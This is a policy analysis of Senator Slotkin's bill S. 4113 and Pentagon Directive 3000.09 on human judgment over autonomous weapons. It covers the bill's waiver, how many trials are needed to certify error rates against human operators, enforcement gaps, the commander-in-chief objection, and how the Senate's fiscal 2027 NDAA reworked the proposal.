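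A waiver for formal development, by contrast, comes too early. The Secretary would have to certify the error rate of a weapon that engineers had not finished designing, and the notice would have to include results from operational tests. An experimental version might supply some data, but the drafters probably took the two stages from the directive's senior review without considering what a Secretary could know at the first one. A one-year limit also fits development badly, since a major weapon can easily take several years.

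The bill also contains a wrong cross-reference. Paragraphs (3) and (4) set the contents and form of notifications "under paragraph (1)", but paragraph (1) contains the certification, and the duty to notify is in paragraph (2). The drafters may have adapted the existing law on waiver notices, which uses nearly the same words but puts the duty to notify in its first subsection. A court would probably read the reference as a mistake. Taking it literally might improve the bill, though, because treating the certification as the "notification" would require every certification to include the full details, even for a weapon that the Army has already fielded.

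The Secretary must notify Congress within five days of a modification that substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures. Under the directive, a change on that scale can require an approved weapon to go through senior review again. The bill doesn't make clear whether the old waiver still covers the altered weapon.

### The directive has a waiver too

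Paragraph 4.2 of the Department of Defense directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries involved in the review, or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, can request the waiver. Each reviewing official can block a weapon, so an official whose colleagues were opposed could ask the Deputy Secretary to bypass them. The directive doesn't define urgent military need or put a time limit on the waiver.

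The directive's waiver is easier to get than the bill's, but it sets aside less. It covers only section 4, which sets out the review, and paragraph 1.2.c, which requires it. It cannot cover the human-judgment standard in paragraph 1.2.a, or paragraph 2.9.a, which repeats that standard as a duty of the military services. If the deputy waived review of the loitering munition, the Army would still have to design it to allow appropriate human judgment, test it and train its operators.

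The bill's waiver, by contrast, lifts the ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision. It probably also lifts the second sentence of (b)(3), because the bill uses the plural "prohibitions".

| | Waiver under S. 4113 | Waiver under paragraph 4.2 of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The Secretary, personally | The Deputy Secretary |
| Reason | Extraordinary national security circumstances | Urgent military need |
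| Performance test | No worse than trained human operators | None |
| Duration | Up to a year, renewable | No stated limit |
| What it sets aside | The human-judgment standard as law, and probably the legal duty to follow the directive | The senior review |
| Notice to Congress | Within five days | Within 30 days, under existing law |

The contrast is slightly weaker than the table suggests, because Section 4 of the directive also requires the senior officials to verify that a weapon allows appropriate human judgment. Waiving their review leaves the human-judgment rule in place but removes the most senior check on whether the Army has followed it. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes" and points out that the review could be waived even for a weapon designed to target people.

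Lawyers would still have to review the weapon. Under the 2012 directive, the deputy could waive everything in the senior review except the legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate paragraph that the deputy can't waive still requires a legal review of every weapon the directive covers. A waiver would therefore remove the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete, but not the legal review itself.

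The bill's waiver sets aside only the statute, so the directive would still apply as Pentagon policy. A Secretary who waived the ban for a munition that left no room for human judgment would still be breaking the department's own design rule, and paragraph 4.2 provides no exception to that rule.

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, however, and a Secretary determined enough to waive a statute would hardly be deterred by a department policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the rewrite in June, to be finished within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no new version seems to have become public since.

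The memorandum also limits military AI by requiring it to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That requirement would be hard to meet with a munition that nobody could contact. But a president can replace a memorandum even more easily than the Pentagon can replace a directive. The 2023 text of the directive does protect the human-judgment standard, but that protection lasts only as long as the administration wants it to.

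How the two waivers fit together is unclear from the bill's text, because paragraph 4.2 is part of the directive that S. 4113 would make binding. The Pentagon could argue that a weapon is consistent with the directive if the deputy has properly waived its review. It would then need the bill's stricter waiver only to use lethal force without appropriate judgment and supervision, or to break one of the directive's other rules, such as those on testing. But development and fielding are the two stages of the senior review, and Congress would have had little reason to require notice of waivers for them if the deputy could already waive both.

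### How many tests the error rate needs

The Secretary must certify that the probability of a result "inconsistent with commander intent" is no higher than the documented error rate of trained human operators doing equivalent work in equivalent conditions. For example, if operators shown the same camera images make the wrong decision 2% of the time, the Army has to show that the munition's error rate is 2% or lower.

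If the true rate were exactly 2%, the munition would have a 98% chance of getting through one trial without an error. Its chance of getting through $n$ independent trials would be $0.98^n$. Testers who want 95% confidence need enough trials that a munition this bad would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record. For a human error rate $p$, that means

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

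If human operators err 2% of the time ($p = 0.02$), the answer is 148.3, so the Army needs 149 trials without an error. If they err only 0.1% of the time, it needs 2,995.

The bill doesn't specify a confidence level. If testers accepted 50% confidence, they would need only the number of trials in the last column below, but a munition no better than the human rate would have up to an even chance of passing.

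| Human error rate | Error-free trials for 95% confidence | Error-free trials for 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 14 |
| 2% | 149 | 35 |
| 1% | 299 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 693 |

A single error in the tests raises the number of trials needed. If the human error rate is 2%, the Army would need 236 trials with one error to reach the same 95% confidence.

A good weapon can also fail a short test. A munition that errs 1% of the time, half as often as the operators in this example, has only about a 22% chance of completing 149 trials without an error. In a longer test of 1,000 trials, a munition could make up to 12 errors and still meet the 95% standard, so this one would pass about four times in five. The Army would therefore need a great many trials to prove that a weapon is slightly better than people.

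Running this many trials would be daunting with explosives. Software is easier to test, since testers can run thousands of recorded images through a classifier in an afternoon, but the notice to Congress has to include results from realistic developmental and operational testing. For a loitering munition, that testing should involve jamming, bad weather and decoys. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the intended use. The Army would learn little about how a weapon performs in a foggy valley by flying it over the same field 149 times on a clear day.

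### The human baseline

The bill requires a "documented" human error rate but doesn't assign anyone to document it. The Pentagon's test director would be a natural choice. Under the current text, the service that wants the weapon could measure the operators' error rate itself or pick the most convenient figure from earlier studies.

If testers observe 200 human decisions and record four errors, the measured error rate is 2%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The munition would need 59 error-free trials if the human rate is 5%, and 598 if it is 0.5%. The bill doesn't address this uncertainty.

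A high human error rate would make the test easy to pass. If the Secretary used the 16% error rate of the human analysts in Maven's early tests, the munition would need only 18 trials without an error, and it could meet the standard while being wrong about nearly one vehicle in six.

The "equivalent conditions" requirement is also hard to apply where autonomous weapons would be most useful. Under heavy jamming, a remote operator can't see the target, so there may be no human performance to measure. In missile defense, a person may be too slow to respond at all, so almost any machine would do better. For the loitering munition, testers would have to decide whether operators get only the munition's camera feed or also radio reports from troops nearby, and whether they may wait for a better look. Giving the operators less information and time would make the machine look better by comparison.

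It also isn't clear whether the operators can use AI. If software marks possible tanks and a person checks them, the two together may well make fewer mistakes than either would alone. This arrangement is often the realistic alternative to full autonomy, so it would be the sensible comparison. But a Secretary could use unaided operators for the comparison and still comply with the bill's wording.

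The bill doesn't specify whether the Secretary should report the error rate per vehicle examined or per attack. If munitions in a test examined 300 vehicles and attacked five of them, including one tractor by mistake, the error rate would be 0.3% per vehicle examined and 20% per attack.

### What a single rate hides

"Inconsistent with commander intent" covers mistakes of very different severity. If a commander wants enemy tanks destroyed, attacking a farmer's tractor and letting a tank escape are both inconsistent with that intent. Suppose testers show 100 tanks and 100 tractors to human operators, who miss eight tanks and attack two tractors, an error rate of 5%. The munition misses one tank and attacks seven tractors, an error rate of 4%. The munition passes the test because its error rate is lower, even though it attacks more than three times as many tractors.

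The directive's definition of an unintended engagement is somewhat better on this point than the bill's certification, which refers only to the commander's intent. The directive's definition concerns force against the wrong targets and includes unacceptable collateral damage. Under the certification, if a careless commander intended to destroy every vehicle in the square, hitting a tractor wouldn't count as an error, although it could still violate the law of war. The notice to Congress is broader, because it must also include test results on misidentified targets and unintended actions.

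An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 munitions each make one decision a day, with an error rate of 2%. If their errors are independent, about 20 go wrong each day, and almost never more than 40. But all 1,000 run the same software, so they might share a fault that appears only in certain conditions. If those conditions occur one day in 50, and the munitions make no other errors, the average is still 20 errors a day, but every munition attacks the wrong thing on the same day. Human operators can also share mistakes, for instance when they all receive the same bad intelligence, but they are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment, and some may notice and stop.

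An enemy can deliberately create conditions in which a targeting algorithm fails. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that an algorithm trained in one environment can give wrong answers with high confidence in another, and that adversaries will exploit this. Once an enemy discovers that a pattern of netting fools the classifier, every tank crew can use it, and the error rate from last month's tests is then a poor guide to how the weapon will perform.

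An enemy might also want the weapon to hit the wrong people. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego pointed out that an accident involving allied troops or local civilians could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. A test of how often the weapon errs by chance doesn't measure how easily an enemy could cause such an accident.

S. 4113 partly addresses this by requiring realistic tests and a notice that describes how the Pentagon will monitor the weapon after deployment. But the Secretary doesn't have to withdraw the waiver if monitoring shows that the weapon's performance has worsened. The Secretary doesn't have to consider the error rate again until renewal, which could be a year away.

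Despite its faults, the test is more concrete than anything in the directive, which sets no pass mark. Congress could improve the test fairly easily by counting wrongful attacks separately, naming a confidence level and giving the measurements to the test director, but it would find it harder to write a rule for an enemy who keeps changing tactics.

### How strict is the waiver?

Experts who spoke to Responsible Statecraft disagreed about the bill's exceptions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in Slotkin's bill and a similar one by Senator Gillibrand "very strict", because senior Pentagon officials would have to explain the extraordinary circumstances credibly. But he conceded that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

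Roberto González, the anthropologist who called the word "appropriate" a loophole, was more skeptical of both bills. He asked why Congress should bother to regulate military AI if an official like Emil Michael could approve the most consequential uses under Gillibrand's bill. Slotkin's ban on delegation partly addresses his objection, but it doesn't help much if the Secretary agrees with the under secretary, and Hegseth's January memorandum put speed first. González also asked what penalties violators would face. S. 4113 contains none, even for a false certification.

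John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, acknowledged that national security bills often include waivers. He argued that Congress should have to vote before the military uses weapons that could kill civilians with little or no human intervention. He objected to waivers that depend only on the executive branch's own findings and reports.

Klare is right that the conditions are demanding as written. No Secretary could honestly certify an untested weapon, and an official who has to sign personally will probably ask more questions than one who can pass the job to a deputy. But Ramming Chappell's objection seems stronger, because nobody outside the Pentagon has to agree that the circumstances are extraordinary or that the error rate is sound. Klare expects a credible explanation, but under the bill the waiver doesn't depend on Congress finding it credible.

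Requiring Congress to vote on a waiver in advance could delay the response to an emergency, since Congress can be slow. Slotkin could address most of this problem by letting the Secretary's waiver take effect immediately but expire after, say, 60 days unless Congress approved it.

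## What changes when the policy becomes a statute

The waiver in S. 4113 would exempt one weapon at a time from the ban. Without the bill, the Pentagon can change the rules for every weapon at once by rewriting Directive 3000.09, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered it to do so.

### The rewrite

The White House text of the order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), is vague about what the update should contain. The update must account for the "rapidly evolving capabilities" of AI, ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy on AI. That policy directs national security agencies both to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable. A Pentagon official could cite the first instruction to justify abolishing the senior review, or the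 second to justify keeping it. The memorandum doesn't mention the human-judgment standard, and its only reference to "human oversight" is in a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the memorandum's yearly reviews as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The old renewals came ten years apart. The reviews could keep the rules current, but they also give each Secretary a chance every year to loosen them.

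Three months after the September 3 deadline, there still seems to be no public update. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, since the memorandum doesn't require publication.

The Pentagon quietly changed a related policy this year. In April, it approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents reported by Bloomberg and relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The press reported the change only in June. The doctrine guides the staffs who choose targets and is separate from Directive 3000.09. S. 4113 would probably not have prevented the change, because the bill doesn't cover software that only recommends targets.

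The order to rewrite the directive worried Democrats in Congress, NOTUS reported. Gallego, who represents Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum and asked for answers by June 26. His questions included whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organization for such weapons, had anyone assigned to preventing civilian harm. Emil Michael received a copy, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Gallego had heard nothing back when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, and a letter from one senator doesn't oblige the Secretary to answer.

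Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. But he thought Congress could make a difference by passing a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions about force.

### A law tied to one edition

The US Senate text of S. 4113 cites the edition of the Pentagon directive "dated January 25, 2023". AI in autonomous weapons would therefore have to stay consistent with that edition even if the Pentagon later issued a looser one. If a later edition were stricter, the Army would have to follow both.

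The date could soon matter. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The command is supposed to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The officials setting it up want Congress to give it new powers. They wrote on November 30 that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

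The November memo, as Vincent describes it, doesn't mention the senior review. If a new directive let the command's general approve the loitering munition that searches farmland for tanks, that approval would be enough under Pentagon policy. Under S. 4113, the Army would still need approval from the three officials named in the 2023 text, assuming the bill's second sentence covers development and fielding. Otherwise it would need a waiver from the Secretary, who couldn't delegate the decision.

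The bill would also resolve one of Human Rights Watch's complaints about the directive, that "will" sounds less binding than "shall". Under S. 4113, uses of AI "shall be consistent" with the directive, so the directive's duties would bind the Pentagon whether they are worded with "will" or "shall".

Slotkin's bill sets which version of the directive applies, but not which versions of the documents the directive depends on. Under the directive, weapons have to follow the department's AI principles and commanders have to follow the rules of engagement, and the Pentagon could rewrite either without changing the directive. Senator Gillibrand's bill addresses a similar problem by adopting a Pentagon AI policy as it stood on January 1, 2025.

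An old text can also become hard to apply for mundane reasons, such as a reorganization. The 2012 directive gave one of the three votes in the senior review to the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. In 2018, on instructions from Congress, the Pentagon split that job between two new under secretaries. If a statute had required the Army to follow the 2012 text, lawyers would have had to work out which of the two now held the vote.

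### The interrogation manual

Congress has required the military to follow one of its own manuals before. It passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq. The main sponsor was Senator John McCain, who had been tortured by North Vietnamese guards as a prisoner of war. The act barred the military from using any interrogation technique on prisoners in its custody unless the Army's field manual on interrogation authorized and listed the technique. It didn't specify an edition of the manual.

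Because the law's reference to the manual was undated, the Army could change what the law allowed by editing the manual, and a new edition was already on the way. In December 2005, while McCain was still negotiating with the White House, The New York Times reported that the Army had prepared a classified addendum of interrogation methods. The Army eventually published the whole manual in September 2006. The new edition was stricter in some ways, explicitly prohibiting waterboarding, hooding and the use of dogs. But it also loosened the rules by adding a technique called separation, which let interrogators isolate certain prisoners. Critics objected that the rules for separation guaranteed those prisoners only four hours of continuous sleep a day.

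The 2005 provision didn't cover prisoners held by the CIA. President Obama extended the manual to every agency by executive order in 2009, and Congress wrote that extension into the NDAA for fiscal 2016. This time the drafters named the manual in effect on the day of enactment "or any similar successor". The law requires the Secretary of Defense to review the manual every three years and revise it as needed to keep out the use or threat of force. It also requires the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect.

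The 2016 rule faced a challenge in January 2017, when the press published a draft executive order that would have revoked Obama's order and started a review of the manual. McCain replied that the president could sign whatever orders he liked, but "the law is the law". Trump never signed the draft. The statute wasn't the only reason, because his defense secretary, James Mattis, also opposed torture. But it meant that a new order alone couldn't have restored the old methods.

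S. 4113 is more rigid than either interrogation law because it has no clause covering later versions of the directive. If the Pentagon improved the directive, Congress would have to amend the statute before the improvement became law.

The comparison with interrogation also makes the bill look somewhat better than it is, because an interrogator can check a technique against a list, while Directive 3000.09 gives a commander procedures and an undefined standard. The meaning of that standard could change over time even if Congress wrote its wording into law.

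### Keeping the text current

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on military AI will be outdated six months later. The 2023 directive shows some signs of age. Just Security argues that it doesn't make clear how tightly bounded a "specific target group" has to be. The directive also has no obvious place for AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step operations.

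CSIS proposes a new definition of an autonomous weapon that would cover munitions and also software that commands weapons, if the software can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The existing definition may already cover some of this software when it works with a missile launcher as one system. A new directive could remove the doubt, but courts applying S. 4113 would presumably still use the 2023 definition. The Pentagon could follow the broader definition as policy, but officials could drop it at any time.

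Rounds's six-month figure seems too pessimistic for most of the directive, though. The directive requires the Army to test weapons against an enemy trying to fool them and to get senior approval before fielding most autonomous ones. Neither rule depends much on how the AI works. The 2023 revision left the human-judgment standard unchanged, even though image recognition had improved enormously over the previous decade. The directive's definitions are likely to become outdated sooner than these rules.

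One remedy is a sunset clause. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suggest in *The NDAA* that any detailed rules Congress enacts on autonomous weapons should expire after one to two years, which would make Congress review them. The drawback is that the Pentagon would regain its discretion if Congress then did nothing.

The fiscal 2016 interrogation law seems like a better model. Slotkin could accept later editions of the directive only if they kept the human-judgment standard, realistic testing and the senior review, and the Pentagon published them in advance. That would let officials improve the definitions but not remove the main safeguards. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so it could regularly correct anything that turned out badly.

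### What Congress already learns

Three existing laws require the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees about the directive and its use. Basumallik and colleagues describe them as successive attempts by Congress to learn more about how the department applies the policy.

| Law | When the duty applies | What the committees receive |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 NDAA, section 251 | After any change to the directive | A briefing within 30 days on the change and the reasons for it |
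| Fiscal 2025 NDAA, section 1066 | Every year through 2029 | A report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including waivers |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1061 | After a waiver under the directive | Written notice within 30 days |

Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* also added provisions on legal reviews of these weapons to the fiscal 2025 law.

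The Pentagon therefore can't lawfully keep a new directive secret from the committees. If officials issued one by the September deadline, they had to brief Congress by early October. But the committees don't have to tell the public, and a briefing after the directive is issued gives them no power to block it.

The reporting laws also depend on the directive keeping roughly its present form. If the Pentagon abolished the senior review, it would have no approvals to report and no reviews to waive. Congress would hear about the abolition, but later annual reports might contain very little. S. 4113 would prevent this by making the 2023 version of the review a legal duty, at least for weapons that use AI.

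Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon has to tell Congress how long it expects a waiver to last, but doesn't have to report when one lasts longer than expected. They add that a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in later annual reports. A weapon could then operate for years on a waiver that Congress had heard about only once. The bill's own waivers would be less of a problem because they have a one-year limit.

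### Who would enforce the ban

S. 4113 contains no penalty, no right to sue and no limit on funding. If a commander launched the loitering munition without a waiver and without asking what else in the area might look like a tank, and it killed a farmer on a tractor, the bill itself would not penalize the commander or give anyone a right to sue.

The farmer's family could show an injury, which most other plaintiffs couldn't. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete harm that has happened or is about to happen. An advocacy group that only objected to autonomous weapons wouldn't have standing. Members of Congress who complained that the Pentagon had ignored their statute probably wouldn't either, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that a group of legislators lacked standing.

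But the family would still need a law that let them sue. Courts are reluctant to infer a right to sue that Congress didn't write. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies, excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim damages from the government, excludes injuries in foreign countries.

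Judges also avoid ruling on military strikes. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that the United States had destroyed with cruise missiles. In 2017 it dismissed another by relatives of two Yemeni men who died in a drone strike. The court treated both strikes as political questions, meaning decisions that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.

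A statute might weaken that defense. In the factory case Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, agreed that the owners should lose but argued that the political question doctrine shouldn't block claims that the executive broke a statute. On that view a court could decide whether the Pentagon had violated S. 4113, but it would have to decide how much human judgment was appropriate in that field on that day, and most judges would prefer not to rule on that.

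Military justice offers a better chance. Service members have to obey lawful orders, and an order that contradicts a federal statute isn't lawful. If the Secretary of Defense ordered the Army to use the munition in violation of Directive 3000.09, the order could arguably override the directive, which is only department policy. But the Secretary could make an order that violated S. 4113 lawful only by granting a waiver, so an officer who refused it would have a much stronger defense. Refusing would still be risky, because military courts presume that orders are lawful and a prosecutor could argue that the commander's judgment had been appropriate.

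Prosecutors could also charge the commander with dereliction of duty. The bill would add less here, because the duty can come from a regulation or an order as well as from a statute. A court-martial could not try the Secretary, who is a civilian.

The department's inspector general can already investigate breaches of law and policy. The Secretary can stop an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans, but has to tell Congress. The office also has limited protection from the president. In January 2025 Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

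The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and so has more independence, but its October survey measured military AI projects against nonbinding responsible-AI guidelines. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR. If S. 4113 passed, auditors who found a lapse in the testing of an autonomous weapon could report a violation of law, but they still couldn't order the Pentagon to fix it. The department accepted both of the report's recommendations. It had carried out neither by October 22, but the report had been published only eight days earlier.

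Congress can question officials in public. At a hearing on September 16, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, because the technology leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). By then, Congress could already ask about a serious failure in the Iran war. According to NOTUS, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military facility.

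Hearings can embarrass officials and produce evidence for new laws, but they don't stop anyone from firing a weapon. In the Yemeni case, Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that the court had to dismiss the suit, but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke". S. 4113 would at least give the committees specific claims to test. They could ask a Secretary who had certified a munition's error rate to explain the figure under oath.

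Congress could enforce the ban more firmly by restricting funds. A provision that "no funds may be used" for a prohibited weapon would make the Antideficiency Act apply, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress hasn't made available. The department has to report violations to the president and Congress, and a knowing violation is a crime. Lawyers and budget officers might therefore object before the Army bought or launched the munition.

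Even legal limits on spending have failed before. In 2014 the Obama administration moved five prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. It didn't give Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required as a condition of spending money on such transfers. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law and spent nearly $1 million that wasn't legally available, but nobody faced charges.

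### What "any lawful use" would allow

The bill might affect contracts first. In January, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services, which led to the break with Anthropic. NSPM-11 went further in June, directing agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. It also directs them to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, with exceptions of up to a year. According to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), the White House wants to work more closely with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands.

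Under an "any lawful use" contract, the limits on the Pentagon come from the law, so a new law changes what every such contract allows. Suppose a company's model selects targets for the loitering munition, and the Army sends it into conditions that nobody tested it for. Today that could violate Directive 3000.09 and still be a lawful use. Under S. 4113, on the better reading of its second sentence, it would be unlawful and therefore outside the contract. The company could then object without claiming its own veto over military operations.

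A company would first have to learn of a violation, which could be hard if it sees as little of the military's use of its AI as Anthropic does. The memorandum requires AI to operate within the law and government policy, but it bars anyone from enforcing that requirement against the government in court, so the company would have to rely on whatever rights its contract gave it.

The range of uses the contract allows would also widen again whenever the Secretary granted a waiver, because the waived use would become lawful. A company that objected to the waiver would be back in Anthropic's position. S. 4113 would not help a company that wanted to keep its model out of fully autonomous weapons altogether.

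### The commander-in-chief objection

A president who disliked the ban could argue that Congress had no power to pass it. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and choosing how to attack an enemy is close to the center of that job. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote, in a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan*, that Congress can't interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A rule about how much judgment a commander must exercise before launching a munition looks rather like such interference.

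Presidents have used this argument against similar laws. When George W. Bush signed the Detainee Treatment Act, he added a statement that he would interpret its limits consistently with his authority as commander in chief. Many readers thought he was reserving the right to ignore those limits.

The argument that Congress can restrict how weapons are used starts with its constitutional power to make "Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Congress has used that power to enact the military's whole criminal code and to regulate the treatment of prisoners. It also decides which weapons to fund, so it would be odd if it couldn't set conditions on their use.

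The Supreme Court has enforced limits like this in wartime. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the Navy to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports. The executive branch told captains to seize ships sailing *from* them as well. One captain obeyed, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the court held him personally liable for the damage. In 1952, when the court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he defies Congress. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the court held that President Bush's military commissions were illegal because they broke rules Congress had set.

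The reply seems stronger for S. 4113 because the bill sets a general rule for a class of weapons without dictating where or when the president attacks. The objection would be strongest if an enemy attacked suddenly and the only weapon that could respond in time didn't meet the standard. But the Secretary could waive the ban with a signature, so a president would find it hard to argue that Congress had left the country defenseless.

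A court might never decide the question, because a plaintiff would first have to overcome the same obstacles as the farmer's family. The executive branch's own lawyers would probably decide it instead, and they have often taken a broad view of presidential power.

### An unwritten promise

Trump has reportedly made a commitment on human involvement to China rather than to Congress. After he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House said in writing that President Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear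 weapons.

The Shenzhen understanding has no force in American law, so an officer wouldn't break the law just by ignoring it. The Senate hasn't approved it as a treaty, and Congress hasn't passed a statute to carry it out. As Bessent described it, the understanding is also looser than the human-judgment standard, because it requires only that a human be involved. The commander who launches the loitering munition meets that requirement, however little thought goes into the launch.

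The promise could still have diplomatic value, because each government can now accuse the other of breaking it. S. 4113, by contrast, would bind the Pentagon in law but would not restrain China, and a Secretary who wanted a waiver could cite Chinese weapons as the extraordinary circumstance.

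## What Congress did with the proposal

A bill with a single sponsor from the minority party rarely passes on its own. Slotkin's proposal had a better chance as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. She expected her language to be in the Senate bill's base text, the draft the Armed Services Committee starts from. Opponents would then need the votes to remove it.

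The committee finished its fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 10. The base text restricted AI in weapons, but other Democrats had written most of the language. Liang found that it largely tracks a bill introduced on June 8 by Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat. It also includes substantial portions of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The Republican majority accepted the text, and on June 15 the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, sent the defense bill to the Senate floor as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

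### Which of Slotkin's words survived

Slotkin's ban covers "the employment of lethal force by autonomous weapon systems" if human judgment and supervision fall short of appropriate levels. Coons and Reed's bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, uses the same phrase about lethal force but a slightly different standard, "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the same standard from the committee's text.

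The later version omits the words "and supervision", which in S. 4113 might have meant that somebody must be able to stop the weapon. Without them, the best argument that the ban covers a munition that keeps attacking after it loses its radio link is gone. The new word "incorporation" may also weaken the ban. The Pentagon could argue that an attack "incorporated" judgment even if the commander launched the munition without any thought, because engineers and senior officials had exercised judgment earlier.

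The ban became broader in another respect. S. 4113 applies only to weapons that use AI, while the Coons-Reed bill covers any use of "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability". Bloomberg Law describes the committee's ban in similar terms. With this wording, the Pentagon could no longer avoid the ban by classifying the software in an old ship's gun as "automation" rather than AI.

Coons and Reed also treated Directive 3000.09 differently. Slotkin's bill makes the January 2023 edition binding by citing its date, while theirs copies many of the directive's conditions into title 10 of the U.S. Code, the permanent law on the armed forces. Where their bill relies on other Pentagon policies, such as those on legal reviews, it usually refers to the current version or a "successor," so the Pentagon could update the details but not the main conditions.

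Just Security considers the Senate's prohibition stronger than Slotkin's because it omits her waiver. A Secretary of Defense who wanted to use a weapon without appropriate human judgment would have to persuade Congress to pass another law.

### What the Senate version adds

Under the committee's text, the Pentagon would have to design and use its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The phrase comes from Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly got his provision into the NDAA as an amendment.

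Under the committee's definition, as quoted by Just Security, a commander or operator must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which the weapon operates. This is much more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Liang, the committee also requires methods for ending an attack, fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge.

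Supervision is no longer part of the ban but is now a design requirement. If enemy jamming cuts off the loitering munition that searches farmland for tanks, nobody can watch it, call it off or take manual control. Under S. 4113, the Pentagon could argue that limits set before launch count as supervision. That argument looks much harder to make under the Senate text, but it is still possible because Kelly's definition guarantees human responsibility only "when appropriate given system design". If those words are in the final law, the Pentagon could reply that engineers designed the munition to work alone.

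Weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. If a loitering munition hit a tractor, investigators could check what its camera recorded and why its classifier labeled the tractor a tank. But a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it would have to transmit the record first, and it can't do that when the enemy is jamming it.

Liang describes the committee's text as codifying the directive's review process. In the Coons-Reed bill, though, the process differs from the directive's in several ways:

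- The review has to happen before prototyping or formal development, which is earlier than the directive requires for most weapons.
- One official makes the decision instead of three. The under secretary for research and engineering reviews the weapon at both stages and only has to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding.
- An approval lasts three years. It also covers any "substantially similar variant" of the weapon.
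- Weapons that passed or skipped the directive's review would need a new one.

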